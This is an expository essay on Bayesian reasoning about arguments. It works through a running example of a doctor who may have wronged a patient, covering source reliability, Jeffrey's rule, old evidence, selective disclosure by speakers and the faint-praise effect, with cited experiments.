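Suppose the patient's brother says that the doctor laughed about her illness. Before hearing this, the listener gives it a probability of 0.1 and has a credence of 0.5 that the brother is reliable. If he is unreliable, he has a 0.5 chance of making any particular report. The probability of his report is then:

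- if the doctor laughed: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- if the doctor didn't laugh: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and the credence from 0.1 to 0.25.

Now suppose the brother says that the doctor laughed and that the appointment started late. The second claim has a prior probability of 0.9 and is independent of the first, so the probability that both are true is 0.09 before he speaks. The probability that he reports both is:

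- if both are true: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625
- if at least one is false: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

This time the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise from 9:91 to 45:91, which gives a credence of 0.33 that the doctor laughed and the appointment started late. The longer story is more credible than the claim about laughing was when the brother reported only that.

This doesn't violate the conjunction rule, because the figures of 0.25 and 0.33 rest on different evidence:

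| What the brother has reported | Credence that he is reliable | Credence that the doctor laughed | Credence that the doctor laughed and the appointment started late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The doctor laughed | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| The doctor laughed and the appointment started late | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Given the same reports, the two claims together are less probable than the claim about laughing alone. The brother's second report raises credence in both because it increases the listener's trust in him. Doctors rarely laugh at a patient's illness, so a reliable speaker would rarely report it, and the accusation greatly reduces that trust. The second report restores some of it because it describes something likely.

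In this model, a detail increases trust only if the probability that it is true is higher than the probability that an unreliable speaker would include it. Here those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. If unreliable speakers always mentioned late appointments because they are a safe guess, the detail would slightly reduce trust, and the credence that the doctor laughed would fall from 0.25 to 0.24.

### Whether source reliability explains the fallacy

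Bovens and Hartmann suggested that their model could explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy. If participants treat each statement as a report from someone they don't fully trust, they may be right to believe two statements together more than one alone.

Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested this with 60 undergraduates in Cardiff. The students read about Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative, and imagined being told various things about him. They rated how much they would believe each statement alone and all of them together. One group's combination contained a likely statement and an unlikely one, such as that Bill is an accountant and that he plays jazz for a hobby. For the other two groups, the researchers added either another likely statement or another unlikely one.

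According to the model, an extra likely statement should make the source seem more reliable and so make the error more common, while an extra unlikely statement should do the opposite. The results didn't show this order:

| Combination | Participants who rated it above its least likely part |
|---|---|
| Two likely statements and one unlikely | 12 of 20 |
| One likely and one unlikely | 12 of 20 |
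| One likely and two unlikely | 9 of 20 |

The difference between 12 and 9 was not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and participants didn't rate the extra likely statement significantly above 50 out of 100. But the model also predicted poorly who would make the error. Using each person's ratings of the separate statements, it classified 30 of the 60 people correctly, while averaging those ratings classified 37 correctly.

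*Source reliability and the conjunction fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011) followed this with three experiments. Adding statements again didn't change the error rate as predicted, and attributing the statements to a more reliable source didn't increase it. The violinist experiment also counts against the model, because umbrella ownership was the more probable detail and so should have produced more errors.

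One of the 2011 experiments showed that people can judge a source's reliability from how likely its statements are, in a way that fits the model. So the calculation about the patient's brother may describe something listeners do, and it is correct under its assumptions either way. But it doesn't seem to explain why most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

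### Required details and supporting details

A listener can judge how much a detail could weaken an argument by asking whether the conclusion could still be true if the detail were false. If not, the conclusion requires the detail and deserves no more credence than the detail does. Otherwise, the detail only supports the conclusion, which loses just that support if the detail is false.

Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.6 that the doctor dreaded telling the patient the diagnosis. The listener thinks the chance that the doctor acted wrongly is 0.9 if the doctor dreaded it and 0.7 if not. The listener's credence that the doctor acted wrongly should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.82. If the speaker instead concludes that the doctor both dreaded the conversation and acted wrongly, the listener's credence in that conclusion should be only 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

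One conclusion can therefore require a detail that merely supports a different conclusion. Before multiplying any probabilities, the listener should identify the exact conclusion the speaker is defending. A speaker who needs to show only that the doctor acted wrongly can offer the dread as a reason, but should leave it out of the conclusion.

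## Backing for premises and answers to objections

When a listener doubts a speaker's reason, the speaker can look for another reason or back up the first one, for instance by producing the nurse's note of the patient's request. Backing supports the conclusion only through the premise, which limits how much support it can add.

### Jeffrey's rule

The simplest use of Bayes' rule is for a listener who becomes certain of a reason. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for someone who becomes more confident of a reason without becoming certain. If R is the premise and C is the conclusion, the rule is:

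P(C) = P(C|R) × P(R) + P(C|not-R) × P(not-R)

The listener puts in the new credences for R and not-R, and keeps the old values of P(C|R) and P(C|not-R).

Suppose the listener thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the doctor acted wrongly if the patient asked for the truth, and a 0.3 chance if she didn't. The listener's initial credence that she asked is 0.6. The credence that the doctor acted wrongly is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.66. If the nurse's note raises the credence that she asked to 0.9, the credence in the conclusion rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.84.

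Godden and Zenker use Jeffrey's rule for reasons that people only partly accept. A listener who has a credence of 0.9 that the request was made also has a credence of 0.1 that it wasn't, and has to allow for both possibilities. Someone who read the note and then treated the request as certain would end up with a credence of 0.9 in the conclusion, which is too high.

Their objection to ignoring reasons that fall below a threshold also applies to uncertain premises. The informal logician Ralph Johnson recommends removing any unacceptable premise before asking whether the remaining ones support the conclusion well enough. Suppose a premise needs a credence of 0.85 to be acceptable, and the note raises the credence in the request only from 0.6 to 0.8. Johnson's method would exclude the request with or without the note, so the note would make no difference. Jeffrey's rule implies that the note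 should raise the credence in the conclusion from 0.66 to 0.78.

Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, derive a convenient formula for the size of the change:

increase in P(C) = [P(C|R) − P(C|not-R)] × increase in P(R)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. Backing adds nothing if the conclusion is equally probable with or without the premise, and little if the listener already accepts the premise. For someone who was already 95 per cent sure of the request, the note could raise the probability of the conclusion by at most 0.03.

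Strong evidence for a premise is usually weaker evidence for the conclusion. The note multiplies the odds that the patient asked by 6, from 1.5:1 to 9:1, but the odds that the doctor acted wrongly by only about 2.7.

### The ceiling on backing

Even if the speaker proved beyond doubt that the patient asked, the listener's credence in the conclusion would rise only to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that the doctor acted properly despite the patient's request, and evidence of the request doesn't reduce it. The friends who had all heard the same weather forecast faced a similar limit.

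Separate reasons have no such ceiling. The table compares further backing as strong as the nurse's note with independent reasons for the conclusion, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.7:

| Items added | Credence after backing the request | Credence after independent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The first item is worth the same in both columns, but after that a speaker does better by finding a new reason. Even if an opponent proved that the patient never asked, the listener's credence would fall only to 0.3.

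Jeffrey's rule is correct only if the backing leaves P(C|R) and P(C|not-R) unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Suppose, for instance, that the doctor had initialled the nurse's note. The initials would show that the doctor knew of the request, which makes ignoring it worse. The listener might then raise P(C|R) from 0.9 to 0.95, and the ceiling would rise with it.

People's judgments can also violate rigidity. Eva and Hartmann cite experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which learning that something was true changed people's estimates of other events more than supposing it was true did. So a listener's earlier guess about what a request would show may differ from what they think it shows once they believe one was made.

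### How an answer to an objection works

Some objections concern the premise. If an opponent says that the nurse invented the request, a good reply restores the listener's credence in R. An opponent may instead accept the premise but deny that it supports the conclusion, and a good reply to that objection raises P(C|R).

Suppose the opponent grants that the patient asked, but says that the truth might have driven her to despair. Let D be the claim that telling her would have put her in serious danger. Then:

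P(C|R) = P(C|R and D) × P(D|R) + P(C|R and not-D) × P(not-D|R)

The listener thinks that if the patient asked, the chance that the doctor acted wrongly is 0.45 if there was such a danger and 0.95 if there wasn't. At first the listener gives the danger a probability of 0.1. It rises to 0.5 when the opponent describes the doctor's fears, then falls to 0.04 when the speaker replies that a psychiatrist had found the patient calm and well able to cope. If the credence in the request stays at 0.9, and P(C|not-R) at 0.3, the results are:

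| Stage | Probability of danger | P(C\|R) | Credence that the doctor acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| After the objection | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| After the reply | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The objection reverses the whole increase in the listener's credence from the nurse's note. The psychiatrist's reply then raises that credence to slightly above its level before the objection, because it also removes most of a small doubt that was there from the start. The highest credence that backing can produce also rises, from 0.9 to 0.93.

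An answer of this kind raises credence in the conclusion more when the listener accepts the premise. If the listener has a credence of 0.9 that the request was made, the answer adds 0.21 to their credence in the conclusion. At 0.6, it would add only 0.14, because the listener thinks it quite likely that there was no request for the doctor to ignore.

### Reasoning that adds no new facts

A speaker can also point out what follows from facts the listener already accepts. Suppose the listener knows that the patient's results arrived on 3 May and that she agreed to a painful treatment on 10 May, but has never connected the two dates. The speaker points out that the results arrived a week before she agreed. This could reasonably make the listener think worse of the doctor, but the change is hard to explain in Bayesian terms because the speaker hasn't added any information.

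The difficulty comes from logical omniscience, the assumption that a rational person is certain of every logical truth and so knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Bayesians seem to need this assumption because coherence rules out accepting bets that are certain to lose money. A logical truth holds in every possible state of the world, so anyone less than certain of one would accept such a bet against it. A logically omniscient listener would have compared the dates at once, so they would learn nothing from the speaker's remark.

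Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds this requirement absurd. He thinks that not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

Logical omniscience also causes a problem in the philosophy of science. By 1915, astronomers had known for over half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way they couldn't explain. Einstein showed that year that his theory of gravity accounted for the shift, which greatly increased confidence in the theory. But as the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out, evidence that is already certain has a probability of 1 whether or not the theory is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so it shouldn't change anyone's credence.

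Garber answers that physicists learned that the theory entails the evidence, rather than learning the evidence itself. To allow for this, he has the reasoner consider only the sentences that matter to the problem, including the theory, the evidence and "the theory entails the evidence". The reasoner treats this last sentence as a single claim, without analysing its logical structure. The possible states of the world are then all the ways in which these sentences could be true or false. In some of them the entailment doesn't hold, so a reasoner can doubt it and still be coherent.

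Garber adds the condition that anyone certain of both the theory and the entailment must be certain of the evidence. He proves that someone who meets this condition can still be uncertain about what entails what. Learning of an entailment can then raise credence in a theory even if the evidence was never in doubt. Our listener can likewise treat the order of the two dates as a discovery. The results may be three times as likely to have come first if the doctor acted wrongly as if the doctor did not. In that case, learning that they came first should raise a credence of 0.5 that the doctor acted wrongly to 0.75.

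### When a discovery of this kind should raise credence

Garber shows that learning a logical relation can increase credence in a theory, but does not establish when it should. Eva and Hartmann (2019) review several attempts to answer that question and criticize each. Jeffrey, for example, assumed that a theory never becomes less probable when we learn that it makes a definite prediction about the evidence, whether right or wrong. The philosopher Jan Sprenger objects that precise predictions make a theory worth investigating, which is different from making it likely to be true.

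Other critics reject the whole approach. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that it can't solve the problem of old evidence and that ordinary Bayesian methods can. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) criticizes how later versions of the approach handle cases in which a theory explains the evidence without entailing it. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher (2021) instead uses the idea that people's beliefs are divided into separate compartments, which would also explain how someone can know two dates without comparing them.

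Eva and Hartmann's own solution is to apply Jeffrey's rule to the claim that a theory is the only available theory that adequately explains the evidence. Suppose a physicist gives Einstein's theory a probability of 0.8 if this claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If Einstein's calculation raises the physicist's credence in the claim from 0.2 to 0.7, credence in the theory should rise from 0.4 to 0.65.

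On this account, an explanation supports a theory less if there are good rival explanations. The astronomer Le Verrier had suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. If that had still been a serious alternative in 1915, Einstein's calculation of the orbit would have supported his theory less. A speaker who explains the facts should therefore also show why other explanations fail.

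### Learning a conditional

Many arguments are meant to persuade the listener to accept a step from premise to conclusion, such as "If a patient asks for the truth, her doctor must tell her." In their earlier article, Eva and Hartmann treat accepting such a step as learning a conditional, a claim of the form "if R, then C". A listener who fully trusts the speaker sets P(C|R) to 1, and one who has doubts raises it by less. The listener then changes their other credences as little as possible.

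To measure the amount of change, Eva and Hartmann use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each possible state s, it multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then adds up the results:

D = Σ P_new(s) × log[P_new(s) / P_old(s)]

The divergence D is 0 if nothing has changed. The listener should choose the new credences that fit what they have learned and minimize D.

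A listener might have a credence of 0.6 that the patient asked, but think that such requests don't matter much. If the listener's P(C|R) is 0.5 and P(C|not-R) is 0.3, the credence that the doctor acted wrongly is 0.42. The speaker then explains why doctors should respect such requests, and this persuades the listener to raise P(C|R) to 0.9. If the listener has learned nothing about whether the patient asked, the smallest change leaves P(R) and P(C|not-R) as they were. The credence in the conclusion rises to 0.66, although the listener has no new facts about the case.

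The answer depends on what the listener holds fixed. If P(R) were not held at 0.6, minimizing the divergence would lower P(R) to 0.51, and the credence in the conclusion would be only 0.61. But it would be strange to doubt that the patient asked just because the speaker explained why asking matters. The instruction "change as little as possible" is therefore incomplete until the listener decides what the argument was about.

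Eva and Hartmann show that we can't simply treat "if R, then C" as the claim that either R is false or C is true, and update on that claim. In their example, gold is equally likely to be in the north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east of a country. If it is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is one half, so someone who is told this figure learns nothing new. But the claim "either the gold is not in the west or it is in the south-west" has a probability of three quarters. Lowering that to one half would double the probability that the gold is in the north-west for no reason.

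A valid argument can also make its own conclusion less credible if the listener only partly accepts its conditional premise. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.1 that the patient had asked not to know. The listener's credence that the doctor acted wrongly in not telling her is 0.2 if she had asked this and 0.8 if she hadn't, which makes it 0.74 overall. A speaker then proves that she had asked not to know and argues that the doctor should have told her anyway, which raises the 0.2 to 0.5. Both premises are now more credible than before, but the listener's credence that the doctor acted wrongly has fallen from 0.74 to 0.5.

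Garber considered and rejected a method in which someone who discovers that a theory entails some evidence sets the probability of the evidence given the theory to 1, then makes their other credences coherent again. He complained that this could raise, lower or preserve credence in the theory, since nothing determined how the other credences should change. Eva and Hartmann's method determines this by minimizing the divergence. But Garber's main objection still stands, because if the evidence is already certain, its probability given the theory is already 1 and there is nothing to adjust. Eva and Hartmann's method is therefore better suited to a step that the listener doubted, and Garber's own method to a consequence that the listener had overlooked.

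### The chance that an argument is flawed

Real reasoners also make mistakes, so a listener has to consider whether the argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this to estimates of very unlikely disasters. In its example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The overall probability comes from a formula like Jeffrey's rule, with the soundness of the argument in place of the premise.

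Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Such a flaw rate is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which estimated the risk of destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in that analysis had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the estimated risk.

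Another part of the collider's safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural particle collisions have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. (Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.)

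The same calculation shows how much checking helps. Suppose someone checks the imaginary report by a method that would catch nine flaws out of ten and finds none. The chance that the argument is flawed falls to about 1 in 10,000, and the probability of catastrophe to about one in ten million. The check cuts the risk to about a tenth, even though the argument itself hasn't changed. A second, independent argument for the same estimate would help even more. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if both are flawed, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion.

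The value of a check depends on which mistakes it can find. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in calculations, models and theories. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, an error that careful recalculation could have caught. Recalculation would not have helped the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, whose model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. It also would not have helped Lord Kelvin, who estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

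Checking matters most when an argument, if sound, would make its conclusion nearly certain. Suppose an argument would justify a credence of 0.99 if it were sound, and the listener would have a credence of 0.5 without it. If there is a 0.1 chance that it is flawed, the credence should be 0.94. A check that reduced this chance to 0.01 would raise the credence to 0.985. The same check would raise the credence much less if the argument, even when sound, would make its conclusion only somewhat likely.

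### Whether thoroughness persuades people

Speakers might worry that thoroughness will backfire, since every stated premise gives the audience something else to reject. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) brings together several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and finds that it usually helps. They include one by O'Keefe, in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect*, on whether speakers should state their support in full. Positive correlations in the table mean that the first version was more persuasive:

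| Comparison | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller or less complete supporting arguments | 18 | 0.14 |
| Naming the sources of information or not | 13 | 0.07 |
| Refuting opposing arguments or ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning opposing arguments without refuting them, or ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.14 would mean that the fuller version persuaded about 57 per cent of those who heard it, and the other version about 43 per cent.

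The effects go in the same direction as in the calculations about the doctor, where an unanswered objection lowered credence and a good reply raised it. But the experiments measured how much people's views changed, which doesn't tell us how much they should have changed. Most of the studies of named sources used sources that audiences would probably respect, so we can't infer that citing a poor source helps. Listeners who accept a fuller argument because it looks thorough would also increase the average effect, even if the extra material was worthless.

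Some evidence suggests that people respond to the content of an argument when they examine it. Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, and this advantage is greater when listeners think harder, for instance because the topic affects them personally. However, the researchers' division of arguments into strong and weak needs its own justification.

Refutation often fails to undo a false belief completely. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33 standard deviations. But the misinformation still influenced people afterward, by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

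Some of this persistence could be reasonable. Suppose the nurse's note has raised a listener's credence in the request from 0.6 to 0.9, and someone then says the note was about a different patient. A listener who fully believes this should return to 0.6 for the request and 0.66 for the conclusion. One who only half believes it might settle at 0.75 for each. *Debunking* also found that misinformation persisted more strongly when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it. Good reasons that don't depend on the misinformation can justify keeping the belief, but an explanation invented for a false report should be given up along with the report.

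## What a speaker's choice to say more reveals

A listener who hears five reasons to blame the doctor also learns that the speaker picked those five and then stopped. The same five reasons can justify a credence of 0.88 when one speaker gives them and only 0.5 when another does, depending on how each chose what to say.

### Ten considerations and a selective speaker

Suppose ten considerations bear on whether the doctor acted wrongly, such as what the patient had asked for, what the doctor had promised and how well the patient had coped with bad news before. Each is favourable to the speaker's case with probability 0.6 if the doctor acted wrongly and 0.4 if not, and the ten are conditionally independent. A favourable consideration therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and an unfavourable one 2/3.

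The speaker knows all ten but reports only the favourable ones, and there are five. A listener who takes them at face value will multiply 1.5 by itself five times, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1. But a listener who knows that there were ten considerations can infer that the other five were unfavourable, since the speaker would otherwise have reported them. The combined likelihood ratio is then:

1.5⁵ × (2/3)⁵ = 1

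This listener should not move at all. The table shows the results for other numbers of reported reasons, starting from a credence of 0.5:

| Reasons reported | Odds at face value | Credence at face value | Odds allowing for the unreported ones | Credence allowing for the unreported ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.69 |
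| 8 | 26 to 1 | 0.96 | 11 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 58 to 1 | 0.98 | 58 to 1 | 0.98 |

On average, six of the ten considerations will support the claim that the doctor acted wrongly if it is true, and four if it is false, so five favours neither side. Hearing only three reasons should make the listener much less confident in the claim than before, even if all three are true.

Each further reason also counts for more when the listener allows for selection. It multiplies the odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, because the listener learns of one more favourable consideration and can infer that there is one fewer unfavourable one. A listener who understands how the speaker selects reasons should usually end up less convinced than a naive one, but should respond more to the difference between six reasons and seven.

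Listeners rarely know how many considerations there were. If this listener thinks totals of five and ten are equally likely, hearing five reasons gives odds of 1.3 to 1, or a credence of 0.57. This is much closer to 0.5 than to 0.88 because five favourable considerations out of ten is a much more common result than five out of five.

### Why the speaker stopped

So far the speaker has reported every favourable consideration. Suppose instead that the speaker has time for only five reasons and would have stopped there even with more available. Hearing five then shows only that at least five considerations were favourable. How much this is worth depends on how many the speaker could choose from:

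| Considerations available | Likelihood ratio of five reported reasons | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.50 |

If ten considerations bear on a claim and a speaker gives five reasons for it, those reasons support the claim more strongly when the speaker stopped for lack of time than when the speaker had no others. It is therefore useful to ask whether the speaker has any more reasons.

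A speaker who can search without limit will always find five favourable considerations, whether or not the doctor acted wrongly, so the listener learns nothing from their being found. The listener could still learn something from how many considerations the speaker had to examine. The credence should be 0.77 if the speaker examined only seven to find the five, and 0.12 if the speaker examined fifteen.

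### Silence from an informed speaker

Economists have studied what a listener should conclude when an informed speaker leaves something out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report them, conceal them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot lie, perhaps because the law forbids it. He sells more when the buyer has a higher opinion of the product.

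Milgrom proves that the salesman will reveal everything relevant to the purchase. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If buyers assumed that a silent salesman's product was average, at 5.5, every salesman with a product of 6 or more would reveal its quality. Silence would then mean a quality between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would reveal theirs too. This reasoning repeats until only the worst product is left, and buyers conclude that a silent salesman is selling a 1.

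The general proof relies on the salesman always being able to disclose everything. He will therefore never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so they can't be too high for some products without being too low for others. Since they are never too low, they must always equal the estimates that full disclosure would produce.

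Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A speaker with room for three reasons should therefore give the best three, and a listener should assume that any others are no stronger than the weakest of those given.

These results depend on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is concealing something, as Milgrom acknowledges. Suppose the listener gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that the patient asked for the truth, and the hospital would publish its record of her wishes only if the record showed that she had not asked. If the hospital certainly has a record, its silence proves that she asked. If there is a 0.8 chance that it has one, silence should raise the credence to 0.83, and if the chance is 0.5, to 0.67.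 If the hospital never discusses patients, its silence should leave the credence at 0.5.

### Persuaders who search in private

Milgrom's salesman already has his data, but many speakers have to look for their reasons, and nobody sees how often they fail. In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), Felgenhauer and Schulte model a speaker who can keep running experiments, hide the unfavourable results and show the rest. An "experiment" can be anything that might produce an argument, including thinking about the question. The speaker can't invent results, and each experiment takes time, effort or money.

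In their examples, the conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and each experiment has a 7/8 chance of pointing to the truth. At face value, one favourable result should raise the credence to 0.875. But its real value depends on how many times the speaker would have tried before giving up. Every failure makes the speaker more pessimistic about the next attempt, so the decision depends on how large the benefit of persuading the listener is compared with the cost of one experiment. If a single result is enough to persuade, their model implies:

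| Benefit of persuading, divided by cost of one experiment | Attempts before giving up | Credence after one favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.6 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 7.1 to 7.9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 7.9 to 8 | 4 or more | 0.71 or less |
| 8 or more | No limit | 0.50 |

The same true, checkable result is weaker evidence when it comes from a speaker with more to gain. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest this is why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with identical evidence.

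The listener can respond by demanding more arguments. Suppose the benefit is six times the cost, so that a speaker who needed one favourable result would try twice. If the listener insists on two, a speaker whose first experiment fails will give up at once, because success now looks unlikely and would take at least two more experiments. Two results then justify a credence of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for one, but the speaker succeeds in only 46 per cent of cases, down from 61 per cent.

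Here the second argument adds its own evidence and also shows that the speaker found it worthwhile to continue, which is more likely when the conclusion is true. But a higher standard works only if it makes some speakers give up. With these error rates, a speaker who needs n results will never give up if the benefit is at least 8n times the cost of an experiment. Ten results are therefore worthless if the benefit is 80 times the cost. If experiments are free, no number of results can persuade a rational listener.

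Felgenhauer and Schulte apply their model to academic journals. Computers have made it easier to try many versions of an analysis, so editors may need to see more checks before they believe a result. They note that the average article in the economics journal *Econometrica* grew from about 19 pages in 1985 to 37 in 2009, and that the appendix grew from about 6 to 21 per cent of the paper. This growth fits the model, but articles could also have grown for other reasons. They also suggest that editors who limit the number of arguments may be right to insist on familiar methods, since a free choice of method makes favourable results easier to find.

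The outcome is different if the speaker doesn't mind which side wins. A researcher who can publish either answer will stop when there is enough evidence for one of them, so the answer they defend is informative however easy the search was. In the doctor example, suppose a speaker examines considerations until five favour the same side, then argues for that side. If this speaker blames the doctor, the credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.73. If the speaker was always going to blame the doctor and could search without limit, the same number of reasons should leave it at 0.5.

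A partisan speaker may try to look impartial by mentioning some points for the other side. Felgenhauer and Schulte describe a model by the economist Wioletta Dziuda in which dishonest speakers do this to resemble honest ones, and listeners learn to ignore the concessions.

Private search can leave listeners better off. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) models a speaker who designs each experiment and decides when to stop. The listener gets better information than if the experiments were public, and makes better decisions when the speaker has more at stake. One explanation is that the speaker must design a test convincing enough to overcome the listener's suspicion of hidden failures.

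### Faint praise

A selective speaker's favourable reason can lower credence in the conclusion if it is weaker than the listener expected. Suppose someone who has read a patient's whole file argues that the doctor acted wrongly, and says only that the doctor kept the patient waiting for half an hour. On its own, this reason might have a likelihood ratio of 1.2. But suppose the file would contain something more serious with probability 0.8 if the doctor acted wrongly and 0.3 if not, and that the speaker would certainly have mentioned it. The absence of a more serious complaint then has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.29. Together the two have a ratio of 0.34, so the credence falls from 0.5 to 0.26. If the speaker had only been in the waiting room, the absence of a more serious complaint would not be evidence either way, and the credence would rise slightly, to 0.55.

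Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested whether people reason like this. They gave 95 students at Cardiff University an application from James, who wanted to study mathematics at Newcastle. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether Newcastle should accept him, then did so again after reading a reference. The weak argument in his favour was that he was punctual and did his best to look smart. The strong argument was that he was sharp, clever and quick to learn.

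| What the students read | Effect of the weak argument on their ratings |
|---|---|
| Weak argument from his mathematics teacher | Lower |
| Strong argument, then weak argument, from his mathematics teacher | Higher |
| Weak argument from a tutor who met him once a term | No reliable change |

Harris and colleagues explain the first result as an argument from ignorance, like the earlier one about a drug's side effects. Silence about his mathematics counts against James whenever the referee is more likely to be silent about a poor mathematician than a good one. His teacher would know how good he was and would want to help him, so the teacher's silence is evidence that he is poor at mathematics. A tutor who hardly knew him might say nothing whether he was good or not. Once the teacher has praised his mathematics, there is no silence to count against him, and his punctuality can count in his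 favour.

The rating was higher in the second case, whereas averaging would have lowered it. Averaging may have misled people about the witness Chris, but Harris and colleagues suggest that their students avoided it because references are familiar and it is obvious which side punctuality favours.

The direct evidence for their explanation is weaker. They asked the students how likely a referee would be to stay silent about a good mathematician and about a poor one. Among those who had read only the weak argument, 58 of 62 gave answers implying that silence counted against James. But about half of these students had read the tutor's reference, which had no reliable effect. Also, the difference between the teacher's and the tutor's effects was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction.

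### When listeners expect the strongest evidence

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the explanation more directly with a game in which everyone could see how strong the evidence was. A judge must decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", the other if the judge decides "shorter".

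If the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick, the judge should conclude "shorter". A contestant who wants to win will show the longest stick, so the other four must be 6 inches or shorter. If their lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 6 inches, the expected average of all five is only 4 inches. Had the contestant picked the stick at random, it would support "longer", because the other four would average about 5 inches and the expected average of all five would be 5.2.

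The researchers first showed 723 participants an example set of sticks and asked which one each contestant would show. The participants then acted as judges and marked their belief on a scale where 50 was neutral. After seeing a weak stick, such as one of 6 inches from the contestant arguing for "longer", the two groups responded differently:

| What participants expected a contestant to show | Number of participants | Average belief in the contestant's claim |
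|---|---|---|
| The strongest stick | 485 | 34.7 |
| A weaker stick | 238 | 50.1 |

Only people who expected the strongest evidence treated weak evidence as a reason against the claim. A simple dislike of weak arguments doesn't easily explain this difference, because everyone who saw a weak stick had the same evidence.

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with one in which people count evidence against a claim whenever it falls below some minimum acceptable strength. Their model fitted the data better when it allowed for each person's expectations, but the difference between the two models' scores was smaller than the scores' standard errors. The researchers also didn't control what participants expected. Those who expected a weaker stick may have been less attentive, although the study included attention checks and many participants gave sensible explanations. Some may have thought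 that a clever contestant would avoid the strongest stick to seem neutral.

The same reasoning can apply when a speaker ends a strong case with a weak reason. If a speaker gives three serious reasons to blame the doctor and then complains about the waiting time, the listener learns that there probably isn't a fourth serious reason. This should lower the credence of a listener who was expecting one, but not of a listener who thought the speaker had already finished.

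### What a claim reveals about the speaker

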